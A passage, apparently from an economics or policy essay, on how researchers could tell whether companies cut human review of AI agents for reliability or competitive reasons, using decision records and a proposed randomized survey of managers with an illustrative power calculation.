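A company's explanation also depends on what it wants others to believe. A company that sells agents benefits from saying that it checks them less because they are reliable. A company may also blame competition to excuse an unpopular decision or to support a request for regulation that would bind all companies. A statement is stronger evidence if it goes against the company's interest, such as an AI developer's admission that it cut review although errors had not fallen. Even then, managers may be wrong about what they would have done without a rival.

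Records made when a company decides to cut human review would be more informative than explanations it gives later. They could include the measured error rate, the expected losses from an error and from a delay, which rivals had already cut review, and what would lead the company to restore it. If the company wrote that it would restore review once the error rate passed 2%, but didn't do so when that happened, outsiders could rule out reliability as the full explanation.

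Researchers could also adapt Hill and Stein's survey experiment. They would describe the same agent, with the same error rate, to every manager, and randomly vary whether a rival had stopped reviewing. If 60% of managers would keep review when the rival kept it and 45% when the rival had stopped, a study would need about 170 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A second version could hold the rival's conduct fixed and vary the error rate. The answers would be hypothetical, but each version would vary only one factor.
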